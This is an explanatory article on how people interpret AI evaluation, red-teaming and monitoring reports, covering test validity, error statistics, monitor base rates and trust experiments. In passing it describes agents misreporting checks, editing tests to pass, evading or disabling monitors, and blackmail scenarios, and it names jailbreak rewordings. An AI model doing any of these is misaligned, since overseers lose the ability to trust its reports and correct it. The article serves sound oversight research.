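# How people interpret AI evaluation and monitoring reports

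## What evaluation and monitoring reports are, and what they can support

Most people who make decisions about an AI system judge it from reports. A regulator reads the document a company published with its new model, a hospital manager looks at a dashboard, and an engineer reads the log of what a software agent did overnight. Safety tests also help a developer decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to add and what to train for next, according to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

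The documents fall into three groups. An evaluation report gives an AI system's results on a set of tests. A monitoring report shows what a running system is doing or has done. A behaviour report describes how a system acted in a test or an incident, often with excerpts from its record. People who read these reports are in a similar position to operators who watch instruments in aircraft, power plants and factories. Psychologists studied such operators long before language models existed, and research on AI oversight borrows many of its ideas from that work.

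### The kinds of report and who reads them

The simplest evaluation report is a benchmark score. An engineering post from Anthropic defines an evaluation as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tests, and the score is usually the share of items the system got right. Researchers use scores to compare methods, and buyers use them to compare products. The EU AI Act also calls for risk assessments based on suitable benchmarks, as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) points out. For agents, which use tools and take many actions in a row, the score also depends on the harness, which is the software around the model during a test, including its tools, prompts and memory handling.

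A system card is a much longer document, in which a developer publishes a model's test results and known risks at release. The older and shorter model card is a standard description of a model's purpose, performance and limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the model's capabilities, then tests of its safeguards, its honesty, its effect on users' wellbeing and its conduct as an agent. Few members of the public read a system card in full. Its closest readers are outside evaluators and a few commentators, who look for the evidence behind each conclusion. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, did this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined a risk report that Anthropic published in the same month as the card. METR noted that Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most tests of autonomy, so Anthropic's finding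 about the model's ability to automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* observes that developers still do much of the testing themselves. The company that writes a system card therefore often also tests and sells the model.

Monitoring reports have different readers, because someone has to read them while the system runs. A dashboard summarises many events in a few figures and curves, while an alert singles out one event for immediate attention. In a hospital where an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans, a radiologist checks the individual flags and a clinical safety officer watches the trend for signs that the tool is getting worse. This example comes from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight that grew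 out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. The framework describes oversight as work that an organisation divides among several people: an operator follows single outputs, a domain expert takes the borderline cases, developers study behaviour over time, and a compliance officer checks that the others talk to each other. Each of them sees a different report on the same system.

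For agents, the central record is the trace, a step-by-step list of the agent's actions, often with summaries and stated reasons. Some traces also include reasoning text, which the model writes before its answer (many papers call it chain of thought). Engineers and auditors read traces because an agent can fail in ways that its final answer doesn't show, as *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) argues. For example, an agent may say it ran a check that it never ran. The final answer looks the same either way, but a simple program can determine whether the check ran by searching the trace for the call to the checking tool, without relying on anyone's judgment.

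Behaviour reports are the most like stories. One report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes how its researchers thought up situations in which an agent's failure would plausibly do harm, wrote them as simulated deployments and ran several models through them. An earlier study in the same line of research put models into scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage. Journalists and legislators read these reports, as do researchers, and they see the behaviour through a few chosen excerpts.

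### Reading in four steps

Gaube and colleagues model oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then monitor the changed system. Within monitoring, they distinguish whether the right information is available, whether the overseer detects it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. When the overseer is monitoring a report, the same sequence has four steps. The reader notices a cue (a piece of information that bears on whether something is wrong), interprets it, infers a claim about the system, and acts.

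Suppose a coding agent has worked overnight on a company's software, and an engineer opens its summary in the morning. According to the first line, all tests pass. Near the bottom is a note that the agent edited two test files. She may well miss this note if forty other summaries are waiting. If she notices it, she has to interpret it, since the agent may have corrected a typo or made a test easier to pass. She then infers a claim, which might be that the new code works, or the weaker claim that it passes the tests as the agent left them. Finally, she merges the code, opens the full trace or throws the work away.

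The steps are worth distinguishing because they fail for different reasons and need different fixes. Readers miss cues that the interface hides, that arrive late or that are scattered across several systems. Interpretation depends on the reader's earlier beliefs and experience, and on what she thinks the consequences of a mistake would be. Better layout helps readers notice cues but does little for a reader who sees one and misunderstands it. The last step requires more than understanding, since an engineer may understand the summary perfectly and still have no authority to stop the release. Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill and willingness among the conditions for this step, and they warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

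The framework synthesizes earlier research. Its creators tried an accompanying template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it revealed unclear responsibilities. It would take an experiment to show whether people who follow the framework read reports more accurately.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Gaube and colleagues use signal detection theory to measure how well someone monitors. Psychologists developed the theory to study how observers detect faint signals in noise. It sorts each case by what was true and what the observer did. For someone monitoring an agent's runs, a hit is a bad run that they flag, and a miss is a bad run that they don't. A false alarm is a good run that they flag, and a correct rejection is a good run that they don't. The hit rate is the share of bad runs flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of good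 runs flagged.

An observer's hit rate and false-alarm rate depend on both sensitivity, which is how well the observer can tell bad runs from good ones, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer wants before flagging a run. If two observers are equally sensitive, the one who flags on less evidence will have more hits and more false alarms. Neither rate means much alone, since anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything.

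A week without alerts on a monitoring dashboard may mean that the system behaved well or that someone set the alert threshold high. To tell which, a reader needs to know how often the monitor flags runs that are known to be bad. Developers have begun to collect that information. According to Business Standard, an OpenAI publication from October 2026 describes tests of the company's monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable the monitors.

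Usually, a program flags some runs, and then a person reads the flags and dismisses most of them. The person can wrongly dismiss a run that the program was right to flag, but can't catch a problem in a run that the program didn't flag unless somebody also reads a sample of the unflagged runs.

### What counts as a misreading

A reader's interpretation of an alert can, at least in principle, eventually be checked against what happened in the run. Interpretations of evaluation reports are harder to score, because a reader who concludes from a test that a model is safe might be correct by luck. Scoring them requires a standard based on the evidence.

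*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026), an essay published jointly with the research centre CSET, gives an example from laboratory practice. Batalis is a biochemist who writes about AI and biology. In her graduate school's journal club, students asked of every paper what the experiment measured and what claims that supported. Her example is a treatment that supposedly suppresses the production of a protein. The evidence is a Western blot, a laboratory method that shows how much of a given protein a sample contains, and the treated cells contain less. But the blot measures only the amount of protein, not the cause of the drop, and the cells might be making less of the protein or breaking it down faster.

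She applies this to AI tests. Most people cannot name the capital of Laos unprompted, but many more can pick Vientiane from a list whose other options are London, Paris and Rome. A high score on a multiple-choice test is therefore evidence that a model can select answers, which is related to knowing them but not the same. Similarly, some biosecurity tests check whether a model can find errors that testers planted in published laboratory protocols. Finding them is not direct evidence that the model could help someone work out why a real experiment failed.

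By this standard, over-reading means drawing a stronger or wider conclusion than the report supports, even if the conclusion happens to be true. Under-reading means missing or discounting a conclusion that the report does support. Two related terms, overreliance and calibration, describe the reader more than a single reading. Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and calibration is how closely a reader's confidence matches how often they are right.

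Batalis stresses that the tests are not at fault, since a reader can draw too much from a sound test. Anthropic applies this point to its own announcements. When it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. A safety evaluation, in Anthropic's sense, measures whether a model's responses make harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be, rather than what the model can do. It is easy to measure something more convenient instead. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports the company's example of a test that counts refusals in conversations about suicide. A model that refused every question would score very well but leave a person in crisis without help or a referral. Ryan also reports the warning that a model may handle a first message properly and go wrong by the fifth,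 so passing a test of single questions does not support a claim about conversations.

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to get harmful output from a model. In the preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) names three conditions for any inference from a test to behaviour in use. The test needs enough trials to tell a real difference from chance. Its inputs have to resemble those the system will receive in use. And a pass has to reflect a general property of the model, so that the same request, reworded, would also fail to produce harm.

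The last two conditions are hard to meet. Kaur compared the prompts of two widely used safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. By a standard measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. Real attackers may write prompts much more like those in the benchmarks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check. Published attacks have also got past refusals by rewording the same request in the past tense, in another language or as a role-play. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, as saying that it is very hard to ensure that results mean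 much outside the test settings.

The procedure also affects the result. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) describes simulations in which researchers varied only the instructions for an automated red-teaming exercise. This changed both the attacks and the kinds of harm found. A result such as "the exercise found mainly privacy problems" therefore reflects both the model and what the organisers asked for, and a reader cannot separate the two without the instructions.

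A report should explain why its results support its claims. Developers often leave this explanation out, according to the blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

### Construct validity

In psychological testing, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. The idea arose because nobody can observe personality or intelligence directly. Testers choose tasks that stand in for these qualities, and the choice may be good or bad.

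*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a language model benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. A score supports a claim about reasoning only if the task tests that reasoning and the metric captures success at the task. One of the paper's examples of how this can fail is an exam written to be taken without a calculator. Such an exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

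The study is a systematic review that started from 46,114 papers in the proceedings of six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 or 2020 up to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 expert reviewers read what remained and coded 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. Of these papers, 78.2% define the phenomenon they set out to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions concern something researchers disagree on, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers give uncertainty estimates or use statistical tests when they compare models. Some evidence that the benchmark measures what it should appears in 53.4% of the papers.

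The Oxford Internet Institute's press release on the review states that around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them. But the review found that nearly four in five of the papers it covered give a definition, and that about half of those definitions are contested, which comes to some 37% of all the papers. Those definitions may still be clear, even though they are contested. The error starts in the review itself, whose recommendations give the figure as 47.8% "of benchmarks" rather than 47.8% of the papers that give a definition.

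The review has other limits. A second reviewer recoded 46 of the papers, and agreement was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review ends with papers from 2024, so it predates most current tests for agents. It also covers conference papers, so its percentages do not apply to the evaluations that companies run privately and summarise in system cards.

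One way to check a test's validity from outside is to compare it with other tests. Two tests of the same quality should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and a test of a different quality should not simply reproduce that ranking (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 benchmarks. Readers can do a rough version themselves with a table of model scores. If the "reasoning" and "safety" scores rise and fall together across all the models, one general ability may be driving both.

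### Three calculations

Even a perfectly valid test has a limited number of items, and some common misreadings are matters of arithmetic.

If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and we treat those questions as a random sample of all the questions the test's designer could have asked, its score has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. That margin is 1.96 times the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions. Here the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03. The result is therefore consistent with a true rate from roughly 84% to 96%. A second model that answers 94 correctly is not clearly better, because the margin on the difference is about 7.5 points if each model answered a separate sample of questions. If both answered the same questions, comparing them question by question usually narrows that margin. Halving the margin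 takes four times as many questions. The margin covers only sampling error, not errors in the answer key, poor validity or any other problem with the test.

If a model completes 100 independent trials without a failure, the summary gives a failure rate of 0%, but the true rate could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A model that fails with probability p on each trial gets through all 100 with probability (1 − p)^100, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.03. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur applies an exact version of it to AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and finds that a model with no harmful responses could still have a rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174. If those prompts were typical of what users send, a service with a million requests a day could pass the test and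 still produce over 5,000 harmful responses daily.

Kaur then asks how much a run without failures should change a reader's mind. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model fails at a given rate with the hypothesis that it fails half as often, and gives the number of independent trials without a failure that each conclusion requires.

| What a run without failures achieves | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
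|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Would happen by luck less than 5% of the time at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds of the higher rate tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

The table shows how readers can make too much or too little of a clean result. For a harm that turns up once in a hundred prompts, AdvBench is large enough for every line, and a critic who dismisses a clean result is discarding real evidence. In that range, even one failure in 520 prompts favors the lower rate, because the higher one predicts about five. For a harm that turns up once in 10,000 prompts, a model would pass all 520 by luck about 95% of the time. A clean result is therefore almost no evidence about rare catastrophic harms, which worry regulators most. Kaur concedes in the preprint that the mathematics is elementary.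 The weak point is the harm rates, which nobody has measured well for current models, but the contrast between common and rare harms does not depend on their exact values.

These estimates depend heavily on the prompts being independent. Test designers often produce prompts in families, with many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Suppose that each family has 25 prompts and that responses within a family are only mildly correlated, at 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The estimates also depend on whether the tester counts prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the model card of Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, which reports four problem cases among 328 prompts. The testers had drawn five responses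 to each prompt. The card therefore allows an estimate of the share of prompts that can cause problems, between 0.33% and 3.09%, but not of the share of responses that are harmful, although responses are what users receive.

A skilled attacker can learn more from fewer attempts, provided that the attack separates safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur treats a whole red-teaming campaign as one trial and considers how often it would succeed against unsafe models (the hit rate) and against acceptable ones (the false alarm rate). Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign would extract harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign would still succeed against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns together reduce the odds by slightly less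 than that. An attack's success rate alone is therefore a poor guide to what its failure means. To estimate the hit rate, testers have to try their method on a model they know to be unsafe, which may not be possible for the most worrying failures. A July 2026 post from Redwood Research expressed uncertainty about whether current techniques would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model (one of the most advanced models, with aims its developers did not intend) a year later.

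The third calculation is the share of a monitor's alerts that are right. The monitor catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, and 1 run in 1,000 is bad. In 100,000 runs, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 good runs, which is 1,998. So 95 of its 2,093 alerts are right, or about 4.5%. Many people expect a figure near 95%, because they confuse the chance that a bad run is flagged with the chance that a flagged run is bad.

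An alert raises the chance that a run is bad from 0.1% to about 4.5%, so dismissing the alerts as worthless would under-read them. That increase justifies a quick second look at the run but hardly justifies shutting the system down. The absence of an alert is also informative, since only 5 of the 97,907 unflagged runs are bad. The share of alerts that are right depends heavily on how rare bad runs are. If 1 run in 100 is bad, about a third of the same monitor's alerts are right. If its developer tests it on a collection in which half the runs are bad, about 98% of its alerts will be right, and a reader who applies that figure to deployment, where bad runs are much rarer, will badly over-read every alert.

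### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes correct interpretation a legal matter for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in areas such as recruitment and policing. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables human overseers "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output". Under the same paragraph, overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and spot anomalies, and disregard or override its output or stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely, or rely too much, on the system's output. These abilities match the steps from noticing to acting fairly closely.

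The article's wording is narrow. It refers to the system's output, so it directly covers a hospital's risk score, while a system card matters mainly through the separate clause on capacities and limitations. The duty is to enable people, "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider is not in breach merely because an overseer with good tools misreads the screen. The article also does not specify how to establish that overseers interpret output correctly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses that problem.

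The duty is not yet in force for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

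## Experiments on accuracy figures

Accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right, is one of the simplest figures a report can contain. It is also easy to study, since a researcher can change the number and keep everything else the same. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. Most participants were members of the public doing small paid jobs online.

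### A stated accuracy of 50%

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half taken from TripAdvisor and half invented by paid online workers. A simple classifier trained on most of the reviews got 87% of the rest right. Without help, participants got 51.1% right, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

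Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Some saw only the review, while others also saw the classifier's verdict, with or without a sentence stating the classifier's accuracy. The verdicts were the same for every group that saw them. Of the participants shown an accuracy figure, one group read the true figure of 87%, and others read a false figure of 70%, 60% or 50%. Lai and Tan measured trust as the share of verdicts that participants followed.

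Seeing the classifier's verdict alone raised participants' accuracy to 61.9%, and seeing the verdict with the classifier's true accuracy raised it to 74.6%. Participants followed the classifier only slightly less as its stated accuracy fell. Even those who read "50%" followed it significantly more often than those who saw no figure. Lai and Tan concluded that any indication of accuracy, high or low, increases trust, and linked this to older research in which ordinary people and even doctors struggled to act on numbers.

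Participants seem to have misread the figure. Half the reviews were fake, so a classifier with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, and anyone who had assumed it was better should have followed it less after seeing the figure. But the extra trust improved their answers, because the classifier was actually right 87% of the time. Even if its accuracy had been 50%, a participant who was guessing would have done no worse by following it. Some participants may also have taken any statement about accuracy as a recommendation, whatever the number.

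Participants lost more points at the other end of the scale, where they overruled the classifier too often. When a reader and a classifier disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so a reader with no other clue should side with whichever is right more often. Participants who read the true figure could have scored 87% by copying every verdict, but they overruled about one in five and lost about 12 points. The exit survey doesn't support overconfidence as an explanation very well, since about 40% of participants across the main conditions guessed their own score too low and only 18% guessed too high.

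Lai and Tan also restated the figure as a frequency. They added to the 50% sentence that the classifier "is correct 5 out of 10 times", and made a similar addition at 60%. At 50%, the addition reduced trust by about 10%, to a level they could not distinguish from that of participants who saw no figure. This fits earlier research in which frequencies conveyed uncertainty better than probabilities did. However, the added words also explain what accuracy means, and that explanation may have helped more than the format. Lai and Tan also did not test the frequency wording with the 87% figure, so they could not rule out that the wording reduces trust even when accuracy is high.

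### Stated accuracy against experience

People who use a system for a while can compare its reported accuracy with the results they see. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) studied this with 1,994 people and records of real speed dates. Participants read about two people who had met and predicted whether one of them wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large test set, and others read no figure. The researchers had built four models with those accuracies and chosen 40 dates on which all four made the same predictions, so they could truthfully report different accuracies for the same predictions.

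The most useful measure in these experiments is the switch fraction. It is the share of initial disagreements with the model in which the participant then switched to the model's answer. Simple agreement is a weaker measure, because a participant who ignores the model will still often agree with it.

For the first 20 dates, participants who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than those who read 60%, 70% or no figure. A screen then showed participants their own score so far and the model's, which was 80% in every group. The stated figure accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switching before this screen and 1.4% after it. A bonus for correct answers made no detectable difference.

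Lai and Tan found that people trusted a model more when shown a low accuracy figure than when shown no figure, but Yin and colleagues did not. One possible reason is that Yin and colleagues explained the figure, telling participants that the model's predictions "were correct on x%" of the people in the test set. Lai and Tan added a similar explanation in their frequency condition. Yin and colleagues also had participants commit to an answer before seeing the model's, which may have made them less willing to follow it.

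Seeing a model perform poorly weakens the effect of its stated accuracy but does not always eliminate it. In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model scored either 55% or 100% on the first 20 dates. The stated figure (60% or 90%) still affected switching after a perfect score, but had no detectable effect after a score of 55%. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated figures of 50% and 90%, and the figure affected switching even after a score of 55%. The researchers suspect this was because the gap between the stated figures was wider.

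The researchers had tested their models on 500 people. If the dates in the experiment were typical of that test set, participants could pool the stated accuracy with the 20 predictions they saw. A participant who read 90% and then saw 16 correct predictions would arrive at (450 + 16)/520, or 89.6%, and one who read 60% would arrive at 60.8%. By this calculation, participants should have kept relying almost entirely on the stated figure, and they gave far too much weight to a small sample. But those who read 90% and then saw a score of 55% were right to disregard the stated figure, because a model that is really right 90% of the time would do that badly on 20 cases less than once in 10,000 tries.

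A more charitable interpretation of the first experiment is that the stated accuracy lost influence because participants had learned something more useful. The screen showed all but 68 of the 1,994 participants that they were worse at the task than the model, which is a good reason to follow it whether its stated accuracy is 70% or 95%. In all ten groups, participants agreed with the model more often after the screen, even where it had fallen short of its stated accuracy. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because every participant saw their own score and the model's together.

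Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score, the model's estimate of the chance that a given prediction is right. They also asked participants how likely each prediction was to be right, to compare participants' beliefs with their behavior. In the groups whose model scored 55% in the first round, seeing a stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% raised belief in the model's predictions by 2.7 points, while high confidence scores raised it by 7.2 points.

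Participants had a profile of the couple and a confidence score for each prediction they judged, and an overall average adds less when a reader has evidence about the case at hand. The shift of 2.7 points in response to a 30-point difference is therefore weaker evidence of severe under-reading than it may seem. The model's observed score had the largest effect on switching, at 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for the stated figure. After the feedback, high confidence scores still made people believe the predictions more, but did not make people follow them more. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may follow a prediction only once their belief in it passes some threshold, so belief can rise without changing behaviour. An experiment that records only how often people follow a model would miss that rise in belief.

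### Judging accuracy without a figure

Readers of logs and dashboards often have to judge a system's accuracy for themselves. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, compared the effects of accuracy and explanations on user trust. Participants sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then sorted them again while seeing a classifier's labels. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. It highlighted the words that had determined its label, random words, or nothing. After exclusions, 286 participants remained across the nine conditions.

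Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. On a trust questionnaire, every version of the 97% accurate classifier scored above every version of the 76% one, and the 3% classifier scored lowest. Explanations never raised the score. They lowered it from 3.0 to 2.7 for the 97% classifier, and random highlighting also lowered it for the 76% one.

The version that participants said they trusted most, which highlighted no words, misled them least. When the best classifier was wrong and the participant had at first been right, participants switched to the wrong label in 36% of cases if it highlighted the words it had used, but in only 6% if it highlighted nothing. The researchers warn that this measure varies a lot, because such an accurate classifier gives each person only about one chance to be misled.

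Participants made a clearer error with the 3% classifier, rating it much less predictable than the best classifier when it was exactly as predictable. The researchers had made it by training the best classifier on reversed labels, so anyone who inverted its answers would have been right 97% of the time.

The kind of mistake also affects how accurate a system seems. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed 225 people 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a jacket or a laptop, each labelled as jacket or laptop. Some sentences were easy, such as one that asked for pockets and a hood. Others were difficult, and some were practically undecidable, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". Three invented classifiers each made eight mistakes, all on one kind of sentence, and two others made none. Participants then estimated how many labels were correct.

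The last column of the table below gives a rough calculation of what a careful reader without the answers should estimate. It assumes that a label's chance of being right equals the share of people who chose it in an earlier sorting task. That share was 100% for easy sentences, about 75% for the correct label on difficult sentences, and 50% for undecidable ones.

| Sentences with mistakes | True accuracy | Participants' average estimate | Careful reader's estimate |
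|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73% | 66% | 48% |
| Difficult | 73% | 73% | 62% |
| Undecidable | 73% | 78% | 75% |
| None (mixed sentences) | 100% | 82% | 75% |
| None (easy sentences only) | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Papenmeier and colleagues propose that availability bias may explain the differences, because people remember glaring mistakes more easily and so give them too much weight. The calculation suggests that much of the pattern can be explained without bias. Someone who cannot tell whether a label is right cannot count it as a mistake, and should hesitate to count it as a success. Participants in fact judged the classifier with the glaring mistakes more leniently than a careful reader would have. Several said that they agreed with the label when in doubt. Consistent with this, on the undecidable sentences participants accepted 67% of the labels from a classifier that was right on only two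 of ten.

How accurate a system seems to someone reading a monitoring report therefore depends on which of its mistakes are visible. A system that fails only where its overseer can't check will seem more accurate than one that makes the same number of obvious mistakes.

### Other ways to report performance

An analogy to the reliability of something familiar might make an accuracy figure easier to grasp. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, studied this with loan applications. They recorded each participant's decision before and after the AI system's advice, making it possible to tell which decisions the advice changed and whether it improved them.

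Very different systems can have the same accuracy figure. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reviews are fake. A program that calls every review genuine is 90% accurate and catches no fakes. Another program that catches 80 of the fakes and wrongly flags 80 genuine reviews is also 90% accurate. A confusion matrix, a table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, shows the difference, as do two figures calculated from it. Recall, or the hit rate, is 80% for the second program, and precision, the share of flagged reviews that are fake, is 50%. Many fairness metrics compare rates like these between groups of people, such as how often a program wrongly flags members of each group.

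The evidence on how people weigh precision (avoiding false alarms) against recall (avoiding misses) is mixed. According to Yin and colleagues, a 2015 survey by Kay, Patel and Kientz found that people generally gave more weight to recall, though how much more depended on the application. Papenmeier and colleagues cite the same survey for nearly the opposite view, that people mind false alarms more than misses, and add that nobody had demonstrated this. They also describe a study of a program that found meeting requests in emails. Users thought the program more accurate when it was set to avoid misses than when it was set to avoid false alarms. That may be a sensible preference, since missing a meeting is usually worse than deleting an unwanted calendar entry. The preference can't count as a misreading unless the report states how harmful each kind of mistake is.

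### When a rise in trust is a misreading

Many studies measure only whether trust goes up. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) found that people recruited online gave higher trust ratings to imagined decision processes that used AI when the description included how the model was trained and tested. A tested model deserves more trust than one the reader knows nothing about, but ratings of imagined systems can't show how much more, so these participants may have trusted too much.

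Better decisions don't necessarily show that people understood an accuracy figure. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer et al.) shows that people can become more accurate just by following an AI system more often, without getting better at telling its good advice from its bad advice. This is expected when the system is better at the task than they are, as it was in Lai and Tan's experiment. Readers who correctly understand a figure may also follow a system more and still copy some of its mistakes, because an average accuracy of 87% doesn't show which 13% of the verdicts are wrong.

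Researchers can call a response an error only if they know the correct response, so the most direct method is to ask questions that have right answers. For example, they could show participants the confusion matrix above and ask what fraction of the flagged reviews were fake, for which the correct answer is half. Papenmeier and colleagues came close to this in 2022 by asking participants for an estimate that they could compare with the truth, but that comparison is fair only if participants have enough information to estimate correctly.

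Another design asks participants how accurate they expect the system to be, then shows them the figure and asks again. If someone expected 65%, read 50% and then moved up to 70%, the change would be hard to defend. Lai and Tan did not ask for expectations, so their result at 50% remains strong but indirect evidence of misreading. To judge whether following the system is a good idea for a participant, the researcher also needs to know how accurate that participant is without help. Yin and colleagues collected this figure, and if they had shown it to only half of their participants, they could have measured how much of the change after feedback came from the model's score alone.

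None of these experiments showed people a language model's benchmark score, which needs its own standard for what counts as a misreading. Guessing scores about 50% when there are two equally likely answers, 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and close to zero on a test with open questions. On the last two kinds of test, a reader who trusts a model more after seeing "50%" may be reading the score correctly.

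## Experiments on incomplete explanations and specifications

Suppose a warehouse robot's specification, the rule its makers judge its behaviour by, is to reach the goal within 20 steps and never enter zone A. According to a monitoring report, the robot met its specification on every run last month. A manager who concludes that the robot is safe could be wrong for two reasons. The report may leave something out, such as how close the robot came to zone A, and she may fill the gap with a reassuring guess. The specification may also leave something out. This one doesn't mention people, so a robot that ran into someone on its way to the goal would still have met it.

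These two gaps need different remedies. A fuller report could show her how close the robot came to zone A, but more detail about whether the robot followed the rule would not show her that the rule was too weak. To find that out, she has to read the rule and work out what it permits. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested how well people handle each kind of gap, using simple medical models for reports and simulated robots for specifications.

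### Questions an explanation can't answer

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of a model's predictions on 200 UK adults recruited online, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The model predicted whether a person had a high or low risk of a disease from measurements such as age, glucose and body mass index (BMI). For about half the participants, the model was a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. For the rest, it was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements. Both are simple enough to explain exactly, so the researchers could rule out inaccurate explanations as the cause of any misunderstanding.

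Every participant saw four explanations, each about a different disease and patient. After each one, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. The explanation settled only one of the statements, so the right answer for the other was "cannot infer". For example, a chart of feature importance shows how heavily the model relies on BMI and age, but not whether an increase in both would raise the predicted risk.

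| Explanation | What it shows | Correct on the statement it settled | Correct on the statement it didn't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | A map of how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | A bar for how much the model relies on each measurement | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | A sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse one person's prediction | 53% | 39% |
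| Model architecture | The whole tree or equation | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures are estimates from the coefficients of the researchers' regression. For the settled statements, the same calculation gives results within one point of the published figures.

Random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time, and participants did better than that on the unsettled statements only with the counterfactual. They answered "cannot infer" to 1.9 of their eight statements on average, although it was correct for four. Together with the estimates above, this implies that they gave that answer for about 28% of the statements that the explanation left open and about 19% of those that it settled. In signal detection terms, they were poor at telling missing information from present information, and they were also reluctant to say that anything was missing.

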